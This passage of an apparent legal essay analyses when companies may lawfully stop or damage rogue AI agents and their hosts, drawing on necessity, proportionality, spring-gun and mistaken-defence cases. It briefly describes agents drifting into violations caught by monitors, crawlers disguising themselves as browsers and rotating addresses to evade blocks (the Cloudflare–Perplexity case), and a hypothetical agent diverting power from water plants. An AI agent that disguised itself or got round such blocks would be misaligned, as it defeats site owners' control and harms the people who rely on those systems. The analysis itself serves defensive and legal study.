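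Geary held public office, but the rule did not depend on his office. The court asked whether any person who destroys a house in good faith and under apparent necessity is liable. *Bowditch v. Boston*, a later U.S. Supreme Court decision, describes the common-law right to destroy property to stop a fire as belonging to "every one".

A rescuer who saves a city gets only a small share of the benefit, and might hesitate if he had to pay for a house he destroyed to do it. That is a good reason not to charge the rescuer, but it does little to justify leaving the whole loss with the owner. Geary's lawyers suggested that if anybody owed compensation, the people whose buildings he had saved did. They took the idea from shipping law, under which cargo owners share the loss when a crew throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship. The court left compensation to the legislature.

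Other courts have been less willing to leave owners unpaid. In *Vincent*, the Minnesota court remarked that American law requires compensation even when public necessity justifies taking private property. In a later case about damage from government construction, the California Supreme Court treated it as settled that the state may impose an uncompensated loss only within the limits of public necessity. Both remarks concern government action, so neither clearly requires a private rescuer to pay.

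### Two German rules

The German Civil Code has separate rules for property that causes a danger and property that doesn't. Under § 228, a person may damage or destroy someone else's property to ward off a danger that comes from the property itself. The damage must be necessary and not out of proportion to the danger. Whoever does the damage owes compensation only if the danger was their own fault.

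Under § 904, a person may interfere with a thing that has nothing to do with the danger, but the conditions are stricter. The danger must be present, the interference must be necessary, and the threatened damage must be disproportionately great compared with the owner's loss. The owner can claim compensation even though the interference was lawful.

Suppose an agent threatens to cause €10,000 of damage. Section 228 might allow the victim to destroy a €12,000 machine that is causing the danger, since that loss is not wildly out of proportion to the threatened damage. Section 904 would not allow the victim to destroy an uninvolved machine worth €9,000, because the threatened damage only slightly exceeds the machine's value.

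Messner-Kreuzbauer describes a 1937 Austrian case in which guards threw a mail bomb into an empty outdoor restaurant next door, saving their own lives and a valuable printing machine. The restaurant had nothing to do with the bomb, so in Germany the case would fall under § 904. A company that diverts a destructive flood of requests from its own server onto a neighbour's would be acting similarly.

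American law draws the same distinction less precisely. In *Vincent*, the Minnesota court noted that the dock had not threatened anyone and that the case was not one in which somebody had to destroy a dangerous thing. Under the Restatement, defence of property would usually cover destroying the dangerous thing, with no duty to pay, while private necessity would cover sacrificing an uninvolved thing.

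### The agent and the server it is using

Disabling the agent itself is the easier case. Its program is causing the danger, so § 228 is the natural rule, and the operator would receive no compensation. But § 228 covers damage to a thing, which the German code defines as a physical object. A disk with a program on it qualifies, but if someone deleted the program and left the disk unharmed, a court might have to apply § 228 by analogy.

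The server is harder to classify. Suppose an agent has broken into a research firm's server and is using it to attack a hospital's records. The hospital's security contractor shuts the whole server down, destroying a week of the firm's calculations. The contractor would argue that the server was the source of the danger, since every harmful command came from it. The firm would argue that the danger came only from the agent, just as it would come only from a gunman who had broken into a house.

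The firm's argument is stronger if the contractor could have ended the agent's program without touching anything else. In that case § 904 is the better rule for the lost calculations, and the hospital's side should pay for them. If the agent had taken control of the entire machine, treating the machine as uninvolved would make little sense, and § 228 fits better.

The owner's carelessness may reduce the payment. German law lowers compensation when the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. The Restatement's rule on entering land removes the duty to pay if the possessor's wrongful or negligent conduct caused the threat. The Modal customer had left a program exposed to the internet, so it might recover only part of its loss, or none.

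These rules justify damage only to property. Messner-Kreuzbauer notes that in German-speaking countries, a person who kills, severely injures or endangers an innocent bystander acts wrongfully, even if they do so to save a life. If the research firm's server had also been controlling patients' infusion pumps, the contractor could not justify the shutdown by comparing the value of the two sets of records.

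### Acting for people who never asked

Security firms sometimes discover attacks on companies that have never hired them. Suppose a firm finds that an agent on a rented server is deleting the databases of forty small businesses, none of them clients. The firm could try to break into the server and shut the agent down. In a related practice, security researchers disconnect or take over network resources that attackers are using. The German research centre ATHENE has assessed this practice under German criminal law.

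The firm can plead necessity even if the danger threatens only someone else. Both German rules and section 263 of the Restatement cover such dangers. Munson's opinion in *Ploof* cites *Proctor v. Adams*, a Massachusetts case in which the defendant went onto someone else's beach to save a boat from the sea and return it to its owner. The court held that this was not a trespass.

The Restatement withdraws the privilege if the rescuer knows that the person in danger does not want help. This could easily matter in security work, because a victim may prefer to leave an intruder running while it finds out what the intruder has taken. A firm that acts without asking the victim would not have this knowledge, but it would have to explain why it had no time to ask.

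It is less clear who should pay for the damage. *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden* (de la Durantaye 2014) points out that § 904 gives the owner compensation without saying whether the rescuer or the person rescued must pay it. Courts and commentators have argued about this for a century. American law is also divided. The Restatement on torts makes the rescuer liable, but the more recent Restatement on restitution makes someone else liable, probably the people whose property the rescuer saved, because restitution is about returning benefits gained at another's expense.

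Making the security firm pay would discourage it from helping strangers, but the server's owner would know whom to sue. Otherwise, the owner would have to pursue forty small businesses, each of which could say that it never asked for help. A sensible compromise would be for the firm to pay the owner first and then recover the money from the businesses it helped or, preferably, from the agent's operator.

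*Mouse's Case*, an old English decision that Munson also cites, supports making whoever created the danger pay for the damage. A storm threatened to sink a ferry carrying forty-seven passengers from Gravesend to London, and one passenger threw another's casket overboard. The passenger who threw it did not have to pay, because lives were at stake. But the court said that if the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the casket's owner could claim against him. By the same reasoning, the owner of a damaged server should be able to claim against an operator who carelessly released the agent, if that operator can be found.

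### When private necessity becomes public

The security firm would prefer to plead public necessity, because it might then owe nothing. It would not have to be a public body. In *American Print Works v Lawrence* (New Jersey, 1847), the court described destroying buildings to stop a fire as an individual's natural right, whether it benefited one person, a few or many. In a 1995 Oregon Court of Appeals case, a private contractor pleaded public necessity after its removal of waste tyres sent 263 tons of silt onto its neighbours' land. A planned clean-up is a weak example of necessity, because it usually leaves time to ask the neighbours first.

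The number of victims is an unreliable test of whether a harm is public or private. An agent that steals customer lists from forty shops has arguably caused forty private losses, while one that shuts down a single water company may cause a public disaster, because thousands of people depend on the company and can't protect themselves.

Fire is the best model for deciding which attacks by an AI agent justify harming an innocent party's property, because it spreads from building to building and leaves no time to consult the owners. An agent that copies itself to new machines and wipes each one behaves similarly, but an agent that works through a fixed list of targets does not, even if the list is long.

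The argument against payment also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the damaged property. Surocco's house was certain to burn. A server that an agent is about to wipe is in much the same position, and its owner loses little if a rescuer shuts it down a minute earlier. The Modal customer, however, would probably have kept its work if nobody had intervened, because the agents needed the machine in working order. Denying that customer compensation would go beyond the facts of *Surocco*, even if the court's language is broad enough to allow it.

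A rescuer's commercial interest also matters. A security firm that acts mainly to protect its paying clients can recover the cost through their fees, and it has a weak claim to the treatment the law gives a citizen who fights a fire.

### Whether necessity would excuse everyone

English judges have worried that necessity has no natural limit. In *Southwark v Williams* (1971), homeless families who had moved into a London council's empty houses pleaded necessity when the council tried to evict them. The Court of Appeal rejected the plea. Lord Denning accepted that people may encroach on property to save life in great and imminent danger, but feared that excusing homelessness would "open a door which no man could shut".

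The worry is especially strong for computers, because someone on the internet is always under attack. If every intrusion counted as an emergency, security firms would always be allowed to access strangers' computers.

The requirement of imminent and serious harm excludes most of these cases. Routine password guessing is a lasting problem, like the housing shortage in *Southwark*, and calls for ordinary precautions. An agent that is deleting a hospital's records is closer to an emergency such as a storm or a fire.

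Surocco's lawyer raised a similar worry by asking who should judge whether a demolition was necessary. The court answered that people must judge for themselves, but are liable if there was no actual or apparent necessity, which "must be clearly shown". It conceded that irresponsible people would sometimes destroy property needlessly, but thought that making rescuers pay even for necessary damage would not prevent this. That seems too pessimistic, because people who expect to pay whether or not a court finds the damage necessary have a reason to be careful.

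The duty to pay for damage done under private necessity is therefore a useful answer to Lord Denning, but it deters only rescuers whom the owner can identify and who have money. It would do little to deter an anonymous volunteer who breaks into servers to hunt for agents.

### Other ways to stop the agent

A necessity plea also fails if the defendant had a reasonable lawful alternative. Messner-Kreuzbauer explains that German-speaking countries generally rule out self-help if the authorities can help in time, or if the person can buy what they need. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), about prisoners who escaped from a Washington jail, the Supreme Court likewise said that necessity is no defence to a crime if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative.

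Courts do not expect perfect decisions in a storm. Putnam objected that Ploof had not ruled out tying up to a natural object instead of the dock, and Munson answered that this was a matter for evidence at trial. In *Vincent*, a witness thought the crew could have moved the *Reynolds* into a sheltered slip, at the risk of running aground on soft mud. The court held that ordinary prudence did not require the crew to try every possible experiment.

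A company under attack from an agent usually has more options than a ship's crew. Hugging Face cleared the agents from its own systems, so it would have struggled to show that it also needed to damage the Modal customer's machine.

The security firm in the earlier example has fewer options because it can't change passwords on the forty businesses' systems, but it can still warn the businesses and tell the server's host. It has a serious plea of necessity only if the agent is still deleting data and the warnings go unanswered or would arrive too late.

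### Necessity and federal crimes

Even a successful plea of necessity in tort might not protect the rescuer from prosecution. Germany's criminal code contains a general defence of necessity, and Hörnle thinks it could protect a person who destroys a robot that poses a substantial danger. The United States has no general federal statute of that kind, so defendants rely on judges to recognise the defence.

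The Supreme Court cast doubt on this in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). The cooperative supplied marijuana to patients and argued that they had a medical need for it. The Court refused to recognise medical necessity as a defence to making or distributing the drug, because Congress had decided that marijuana had no medical benefits worthy of an exception. Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion added that it was an open question whether federal courts could ever recognise a necessity defence not provided by statute. Three justices agreed with the result but objected to this broader doubt.

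A rescuer charged under the CFAA could argue that Congress made a specific judgment about marijuana but none about emergency action against a destructive program. Lower courts also still allow similar defences in narrow circumstances, such as when a convicted felon briefly takes hold of a gun to save a life. Prosecutors could reply that the CFAA has an exemption for lawfully authorised work by law-enforcement agencies but none for private rescuers, which suggests that Congress chose to leave them out.

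The same uncertainty affects civil claims. The owner of a damaged server could sue under the CFAA as well as for trespass to chattels. Even if the court accepted that necessity justified the trespass, the rescuer would still have to establish that this common-law privilege can also defeat the statutory claim.

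## Proportionality: how much interference a threat justifies

A company that relies on defence of property or necessity must show that it was entitled to do some harm and that it did not do too much. Lawyers often call the second requirement proportionality, but it involves two separate tests. The company fails if a milder way of stopping the agent would have been enough, or if the harm it did was unreasonable compared with the harm it averted.

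A response can pass either test and fail the other. The farmer in *Hamps v Darby* lost because he could have scared the pigeons away instead of shooting them, and he would have lost even if his crops had been more valuable. Suppose instead that a crawler makes a small shop's website slightly slower, the shop's old software cannot block it, and the only way to stop it is to wipe the server that sends it. Wiping a stranger's server to save customers half a second would be grossly out of proportion, so the shop has to put up with the crawler until it gets better software or a court order.

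A company that confuses the tests may think that averting a million-dollar loss excuses $10,000 of damage to somebody's server, but it doesn't if changing a password would have averted the same loss for free. The tests also depend on different evidence. The company knows how else it could have stopped the agent, but often only the operator knows what the damage cost.

### Imminence when an agent acts in milliseconds

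Both tests assume a danger that is happening or about to happen. An agent can delete thousands of records before anyone reads the alert, and its operator may need hours to respond. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Perez thinks courts and agencies are worst equipped for catastrophes that unfold before they can act.

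Measuring imminence by time works badly for AI agents. If a danger is imminent whenever it could happen within a second, every agent with a working login is an imminent danger. But if the defender has to wait until the agent issues the harmful command, the defence will always come too late.

The law requires imminence to keep people from using force while somebody else still has time to deal with the danger peacefully. For an AI agent, the test should therefore be whether waiting for the operator, the host or a court would mean losing the last chance to prevent the harm. *Cresswell v Sirl*, which covers a dog likely to renew its attack, is consistent with this test. No court appears to have applied it to an AI agent.

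Under this reading, the speed of agents should not be enough to justify interference without evidence that this particular agent has started to do harm or is about to. Otherwise the reading would invite pre-emptive attacks, because a company could say that agents are so fast that it has to strike early. Such evidence sometimes exists. In one study that Perez describes, a simple monitor caught most violations by drifting agents three to four steps before they happened. A third party would usually get less warning, because it sees only the steps that reach its own system.

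An agent's speed is also a weaker justification for destructive stops than it first seems. The agent may act too fast for the company to go to court, but the company's server can refuse requests as quickly as the agent sends them. Once the company has cut the agent off, its losses stop, and it can wait for the operator to respond.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent is corrupting a company's records, causing $2,000 of damage a minute. The company has reached the operator, who needs 30 minutes to shut the agent down, so the company could lose $60,000. It can slow the agent, cut its session, or break into the operator's machine and destroy the agent's stored state (its saved work, memory and settings). The last two columns add the company's loss to the cost of each measure, first if the threat is certain and then if it has a 10% chance of being real.

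| Response | Harm the company still suffers | Cost to the agent's user or operator | Total if the threat is certain | Expected total at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $6,000 |
| Slow the agent | $15,000 | $200 | $15,200 | $1,700 |
| Cut its session | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Destroy its stored state | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Destroying the stored state failed both tests. It was unnecessary, because cutting the session would have ended the harm for $3,000. It was also disproportionate, because it did $80,000 of damage to avert $60,000 of harm.

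If the operator needed 100 minutes instead of 30, $200,000 would be at stake, and $80,000 of damage would no longer look excessive. The company would still lose, because it could have cut the session. If it could not do that either, and slowing the agent would again prevent three-quarters of the loss, destroying the state would save only $50,000 more than slowing would, at an extra cost of $79,800. The company should be judged against the next milder stop, because a comparison with doing nothing can make an excessive response look reasonable.

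The choice between slowing the agent and cutting its session is closer. Slowing leaves $15,000 of harm, so the company can fairly say that the milder stop was not enough. But a company should not be able to reject a milder stop because it would have left $50 of harm, so somebody has to decide how much remaining harm is tolerable. If the threat is certain, cutting the session prevents another $15,000 of harm and costs $2,800 more than slowing, so it is clearly better. If there is only a 10% chance that the agent is doing any harm, cutting the session prevents another $1,500 of harm on average, so slowing is better. The two options are equally good when the probability is about 19%.

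The company can often do better by combining slowing and cutting than by using either alone. Suppose the staff slow the agent at once, take four minutes to find out whether the threat is real, and cut the session only if it is. If the threat is real, this costs $5,200: $2,000 of further damage (at $500 a minute while the agent is slowed), $200 for the slowing and $3,000 for the cut. If the threat is not real, the only cost is the $200 for the slowing. At a 10% probability that the threat is real, the average cost is $700, less than half the cost of slowing the agent for the full half hour. Cutting the session immediately is better only if that probability is above 56%.

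A company that slows an agent or cuts off its session is acting on its own systems, so the choice between the two matters legally mainly if the company has promised the user access.

### Courts do not calculate this

Courts ask whether the defendant acted reasonably, without calculating whether the property he protected was worth more than the property he damaged. McKown won even though the dog he shot was worth far more than his goat. In *Joe v. McBay*, the finding quoted in *Drone Shooting in the News* (2015) was only that the defendant had "acted unreasonably", and it did not compare values.

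Froomkin and Colangelo come closest to stating this arithmetic in their summary for The Volokh Conspiracy, where they write that a defender may not risk an expected loss greater than the value of the threatened property. The 10% column follows the same reasoning. In a BRINK interview, *Robot Law* (2016), Froomkin put the limit loosely, as a drone whose value is "in the neighborhood" of the harm it threatens. A lenient court might therefore forgive a frightened company for doing $80,000 of damage to save $60,000, but it would be much less likely to forgive the company for not cutting the session first.

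A jury would also have to work from what the company knew at the time. The company might know the rate of damage from its own logs, but it would have to guess the operator's $80,000 and the probability that the agent was harmful. The figures are most useful beforehand, when a security team decides which stops to prepare and in what order to try them.

### What the figures leave out

A dollar total doesn't distinguish repairable losses from permanent ones. Restoring corrupted addresses from a backup might cost $15,000, and a court might put the same price on the loss of the only scans of a patient's tumour. When the agent threatens permanent harm and the stop can be undone in a minute, the company has good reason to act on weaker evidence than the table suggests. Permanence is also a reason against destroying stored state, which may be the only copy.

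People who depend on the agent but are neither its user nor its operator may also suffer. Perez imagines an agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and capacity takes days to return. On a smaller scale, the $3,000 cost of cutting a session might be a pharmacy's lost sales, but the table leaves out the harm to customers who miss their medicine. A court would probably count harm to such people if the company could have foreseen it.

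Destroying an agent's stored state may also destroy evidence. The state might show which records the agent changed, and without it the company may have to check every record by hand. It might also show who the operator was and what the agent was about to do, which the company would need to prove if the operator sued. Ending the session instead leaves both sides' logs intact.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

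The table also assumes that a stop does only the damage listed. Perez tests that assumption by comparing agents with three older technologies.

An escalator is the simple case because the danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it is usually safe. An emergency stop is still abrupt enough to throw riders off their feet, so engineers designed a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary use. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranks, until an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them. Hesitating to press the button can be just as dangerous. In February 2026, a man fell and became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

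A chemical plant is different because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power can cause the explosion or leak that the person cutting it wanted to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the plant down in a set order. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

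Stopping one train affects the trains behind it. If a passenger on a modern train pulls the alarm between stations, it alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. The driver then decides whether to stop there or continue to a platform where people can get off safely.

In the worst of Perez's examples, shutting down a machine led to a disaster because the machine had been performing a safety function. In July 2013 a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing forty-seven people.

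An agent can resemble any of these. One that only reads web pages is like the escalator, and cutting it off is almost always safe. One moving money between two accounts is more like the plant, because stopping it between the withdrawal and the deposit leaves the money missing. One that schedules deliveries for several factories is like the railway. Perez adds that a clean stop has to deal with any tasks the agent has already scheduled.

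In the worked example, suppose that cutting the session partway through a batch of changes leaves half-written records that cost $20,000 to repair. Cutting the session would then cost $23,000 in total, so slowing the agent, at $15,200, would be the better choice even if the threat were certain. The company might avoid the problem by letting the current change finish and refusing the next one. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing it to a controlled halt first.

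A third party is usually the least able to tell which kind of agent it faces. This is a strong reason for a company to stop the agent at the edge of its own system, where the company at least understands what it is interrupting. It is also a reason to contact the operator early, because the operator is more likely to know how to shut the agent down safely.

### Does a costlier machine deserve more protection?

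Froomkin remarks that damaging a fancier drone is harder to justify. This follows from comparing the harms, because if the threatened loss stays the same, destroying a more expensive machine is more likely to do more harm than good. The result still sounds unfair, because a wealthy operator seems to gain a licence to do damage that a poorer one would not have.

A drone's price is a reasonable measure of the harm done by shooting it down, because that usually destroys it. But cutting a software agent's session causes the same loss whether the agent runs on a $5,000 server or a $500,000 one, and even a crash may cost little if the operator has a saved copy. Proportionality should therefore depend on the loss the stop causes, and an operator's spending on hardware should not make its agent harder to stop lawfully.

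The unfairness is also smaller than it looks, because a victim who may not destroy an expensive machine can still sue for the damage it did, and an operator that can afford such a machine can probably pay. But when an agent causes the damage, the victim often cannot identify the operator to sue. The victim then bears the loss because a stranger's property was valuable, and a court might reasonably allow the victim more latitude to interfere.

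An agent could announce in every request that a hospital depends on it, which would be the software equivalent of making a cheap robot look expensive. The announcement would be very useful if true, because it would warn the company receiving the requests about bystanders it could not otherwise see, but a false one would make victims hesitate for no reason. The Volokh Conspiracy summary proposes treating a robot's false declaration that it is harmless as fraud or worse, and the same penalty would suit an operator that lied about who depended on its agent.

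### Spring guns and automatic defences

People may not have time to weigh these harms while an agent is working, so companies let software decide. The leading American case on automatic defences is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned a boarded-up farmhouse that intruders had been breaking into for about ten years. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun.

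A month later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars, and the gun destroyed much of his lower leg. He pleaded guilty to theft and paid a $50 fine. He then sued the Brineys, and a jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. The court upheld the verdict. A landowner may not use a device to inflict an injury that they could not lawfully inflict in person, and nobody may shoot a person merely to protect property.

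This rule protects people's lives and bodies, even those of thieves. The court did not object to automation itself. By the same logic, a company may let software do what its staff could lawfully do, such as cutting an agent's session. A program that crashes an intruding agent may well be unlawful, but if it endangers nobody, it would be unlawful under the ordinary limits on damaging property and computer-crime statutes rather than this rule.

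The rule matters when the targeted agent runs on a computer that controls something that can hurt people. Suppose a delivery van's agent floods a mapping company with requests, and the company's defence automatically sends back data designed to crash the sender. If the same computer steers the van, the response could kill someone. The company could not lawfully crash that computer by hand to protect its servers, so it could not lawfully set up a program to do it. An injured pedestrian would have a more sympathetic case than Katko, who was committing a burglary. The same would apply to an agent that runs on an infusion pump and sends too many queries to a drug database.

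The company's liability is less clear if it did not know that it was dealing with a van. The Brineys' gun could hit only a person, whereas a program that crashes whatever contacts it will usually crash an ordinary server. The passage of the Restatement that the court relied on covers force "intended or likely" to cause death or serious harm, and a court might find that the program's effect was neither intended nor likely to do so. Justice Larson's dissent would have left the Brineys liable only for negligence unless they had intended to kill or seriously injure an intruder. Even under that approach, a company that attacks machines it cannot identify may be negligent, since it should expect some of them to control vehicles or medical equipment.

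The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) gives further reasons for strictness. Don Ceballos rigged a pistol to his garage door after a burglary, and it shot an unarmed sixteen-year-old in the face. Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have fired the shot himself, but the court upheld his conviction for assault. It observed that deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers. A person on the spot might have realised there was no need to shoot.

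Some courts had excused the owner of a trap if it happened to injure somebody whom the owner could lawfully have shot. The Supreme Court of California refused to follow them in criminal cases, because that rule would make the owner's guilt depend on luck. An automatic counterattack depends on luck in the same way, because the same program might crash a criminal's spare server or a hospital's equipment.

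Software can be more selective than a gun fired by a tripwire. A defence could check whether a machine identifies itself as a medical device, try the mildest stop first and require a person's approval before acting outside the company's own system. These checks would help the company show that it had acted reasonably, but they would not be reliable enough to justify an automatic attack on an unknown machine, because a network address seldom shows what a computer controls.

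Spring-gun legislation may not cover a defence that another program triggers, even if the defence injures someone. Iowa later made it a crime to set a trap that can cause serious injury, but the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) applies only to a trap "intended to be sprung by a person". The civil rule in *Katko* has no such limit, and Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, considers what the case implies for security robots.

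The database's owner takes much less legal risk if its defence merely stops answering the pump's agent, unless the owner had agreed to supply the pump with data. In that case, an automatic block might breach the agreement, and a court could well find the owner negligent if the owner knew that a patient's dose depended on the reply.

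## Mistaken threats: who bears the loss when the agent was harmless

A security team can rarely confirm what an agent is doing before it has to respond, so some of the agents it stops will turn out to be harmless. If the team only blocked the agent on the company's own system, the company usually isn't liable for the mistake, because it needed no legal justification to block the agent. If the team damaged the operator's machine or files, someone has to bear the loss, even though both sides may be blameless. American law has no single rule for this situation, and it excuses some reasonable mistakes but imposes liability for others.

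### The jeweller and the wolf hunters

Auguste Courvoisier lived above his jewellery store in South Denver. One night in June 1892, people trying to get into the store woke him. He took his revolver, drove them out of the building and fired into the air. They threw stones at him, and he fired again. The shots attracted Edwin Raymond, a special policeman, who walked towards Courvoisier, calling out that he was an officer. Courvoisier shaded his eyes, took aim and shot him in the abdomen.

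A jury awarded $3,143 to Raymond, a police officer whom Courvoisier had shot. The trial judge had told the jurors to find for Raymond if he was not in fact assaulting Courvoisier. In *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), the Colorado Supreme Court reversed the award because the jury should have considered whether Courvoisier reasonably believed he was in danger. Under that rule, the loss could fall on Raymond even though he had only been doing his job.

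An Illinois court had taken the opposite approach seven years earlier in *George B. Ramson et al. v. Nathaniel Kitner* (1889), which law students know as *Ranson v. Kitner*. Men hunting wolves had shot Kitner's dog, which they said looked strikingly like a wolf. The court upheld a $50 judgment against them even though they had acted in good faith. They had meant to kill the animal they shot, and this kind of tort requires no other intent. For the same reason, a person who walks across a neighbour's field believing it to be their own is a trespasser.

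The two decisions can be reconciled. Courvoisier claimed self-defence, a privilege that depends on how things reasonably appeared. The hunters had no privilege to claim, because nothing in the short opinion suggests that the animal was threatening them or anybody's livestock. If it had seemed to be attacking their sheep, they could have argued that they reasonably believed they had to shoot it to protect their property.

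A company that damages a harmless agent's machine therefore has to show which privilege it would have had if its belief about the agent had been correct. A company that crashed a crawler only because it thought the crawler belonged to a rival would have had no privilege even if it had been right, so the care it took to identify the crawler would not help.

### Which mistakes each privilege excuses

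| Privilege | Reasonable mistakes it excuses | Mistakes that remain at the defender's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | Whether an attack is coming and how much force will stop it | Unreasonable mistakes |
| Defence of property against a person | Whether force is needed and whether asking first would be useless | Whether the visitor had a right to be there, unless the visitor caused the mistake |
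| Damaging goods to protect property | Whether the damage is necessary | Possibly whether the other side had permission |
| Necessity | Whether serious harm threatens and whether the damage is needed to avert it | Unreasonable mistakes; private necessity usually requires payment even without a mistake |
| Recapture | Whether asking for the goods first would be useless | Whether the other side wrongfully took the goods, unless it knowingly caused the mistake |

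The American Law Institute's new draft on defending property, which The ALI Adviser reproduces, allows force only if "the intrusion is not privileged", and a visitor with permission is privileged to be there. The visitor must actually lack permission, whereas a reasonable belief is enough to excuse the owner from asking the visitor to leave. Section 77 of the current Restatement makes a similar distinction, but still allows force if the visitor intentionally or negligently caused the owner's mistake.

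Public necessity requires that the person "actually and reasonably" believed that action was needed, according to teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School. So a security team whose messages show that it doubted the threat could lose the defense, even if a less informed person would have believed the threat was real.

The law excuses a mistake in self-defence mainly because the defender may have only seconds to act and could die by waiting. Recapture is different because the goods have already gone and the owner can usually go to court. The American Law Institute notes in its comment on recapture that self-defence protects a defender who makes a reasonable mistake, whether or not the other person caused it.

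Mistakes about permission have a separate explanation. Homeowners know whom they have invited, and a guest can do little to stop them from forgetting. This reasoning is weaker for AI agents, because a user may give an agent a password without telling the website. But the website can at least ask the account holder, while the agent's operator may not know that anyone doubts its agent has permission.

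Criminal law is more forgiving of mistakes than civil law because it decides whether somebody deserves punishment, not who should pay for a loss. Under § 20.05 of the Model Penal Code, a person defending property need only believe that the interference is unlawful. In England, the Court of Appeal held in 1983 that an honest mistake could support self-defence to a criminal charge even if it was unreasonable, but in 2008 the House of Lords required the belief to be reasonable when self-defence is raised against a civil claim.

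German civil law draws a similar distinction. A person who defends themselves against an attack they only believe is happening generally owes compensation if the mistake was careless, whereas a person who mistakenly resorts to self-help to enforce a claim owes it even if they took every care.

### A permitted agent that looks like an intruder

Suppose one of the wholesaler's customers gives its password to an agent and asks it to correct a delivery address. The wholesaler's staff see a login from an unfamiliar server and conclude that somebody has stolen the password. If they end the session, they have at worst broken a promise to provide access. If they crash the operator's machine, they will probably have to pay for the damage, because the agent had permission to log in.

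The staff could instead argue that they were wrong about the danger to their records, not about permission. Section 260 excuses damage done in the reasonable belief that it is necessary to protect property, and it does not separately require the other side to lack permission. The operator would bear the loss if a court accepted this argument, but the wholesaler would bear it if the court borrowed the stricter rule from section 77.

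The stricter rule seems fairer when the wholesaler itself granted the permission by giving the customer an account. Similarly, Froomkin says in *Drone Shooting in the News* that a landowner who shoots down a drone that was not over their land ought to pay. But according to the abstract of his article with Colangelo, a fear of robots may be unjustified and still count as reasonable in law.

The operator's position is worse if it disguised the agent. If an agent changes network addresses after each block and presents itself as a person using an ordinary browser, its operator has helped to create the suspicion. That could restore the defender's privilege under section 77's exception, but only if the disguise caused the relevant mistake. An agent that pretends to be human may lead a website's owner to think that a person is shopping, which gives the owner no reason to suspect theft.

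### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a website handles 1,000,000 agent sessions in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful sessions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will therefore flag 95 harmful sessions and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged sessions are harmful.

The detector is still useful, because about one in 54 flagged sessions is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 sessions overall. But for a flag to be more likely right than wrong, the detector would have to raise fewer than 95 false alarms, or about one for every 10,500 harmless sessions.

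A flag from the same detector is much more likely to be correct during an attack. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, the detector would catch 9,500 of them and wrongly flag 4,950 others, so about two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Evidence that an attack is under way can therefore make a response reasonable even if the detector hasn't improved. However, companies seldom know how many sessions are harmful, because the ones they miss do not appear in their records.

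A reasonable company may respond to a flag alone by slowing the agent, asking the account holder for confirmation, or holding a suspicious change until somebody has checked it. It could do all of this on its own system. Under the cost figures used earlier, a 2% chance of harm is enough to justify slowing an agent but not cutting off its session.

The flag alone would rarely justify damaging the operator's machine. A company that knows its detector's error rate cannot plausibly claim to have believed that this particular session was harmful. It could argue instead that even a small chance of losing a hospital's records made the damage a necessary precaution. That argument has some force, because the test under section 260 is whether the act seemed necessary, not whether harm was more likely than not. But a company that crashed the sending machine in every flagged session would hit about 53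 harmless agents for each harmful one. That precaution would be worthwhile only if it did extremely little damage to its victims or the threatened harm were enormous.

Automation also makes it harder to call the error a mistake. Courvoisier misjudged one man on a dark night, but a company that programs its software to act on every flag knows in advance that it will be wrong about 5,000 times a month, though not in which sessions. A court should therefore ask whether the company's policy was reasonable, as well as whether a particular session looked suspicious.

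A second check can change the figures substantially. Suppose an analyst reviews every flagged session, recognises 90% of the harmful ones and mistakes 1% of the harmless ones for harmful. That leaves about 86 harmful and 50 harmless sessions judged harmful, so the chance that such a judgement is correct rises to about 63%. This improvement depends on the analyst using evidence the detector did not use, such as a call to the customer or a record of what the agent changed. An analyst who looks only at the signals that triggered the flag may repeat the detector's mistake.

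Reviewing 5,095 sessions a month at five minutes each would take about 425 hours. A small company may be unable to afford that, which is a good reason to choose stops that do little harm if the agent turns out to be harmless, but does little to excuse destructive ones.

### Cloudflare, Perplexity and the wrong operator

A defender can also be right that an agent is misbehaving but wrong about who runs it. In August 2025, the traffic-filtering company Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around websites' blocks. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still reach their pages after they blocked both of its declared crawlers.

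Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how the company tested the complaint. Cloudflare created several websites on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed, and told all bots to keep out. It then asked Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare attributed the visits behind those answers to an undeclared crawler that imitated the Chrome browser on a Mac and changed network addresses when blocked. It estimated that this crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawler. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler.

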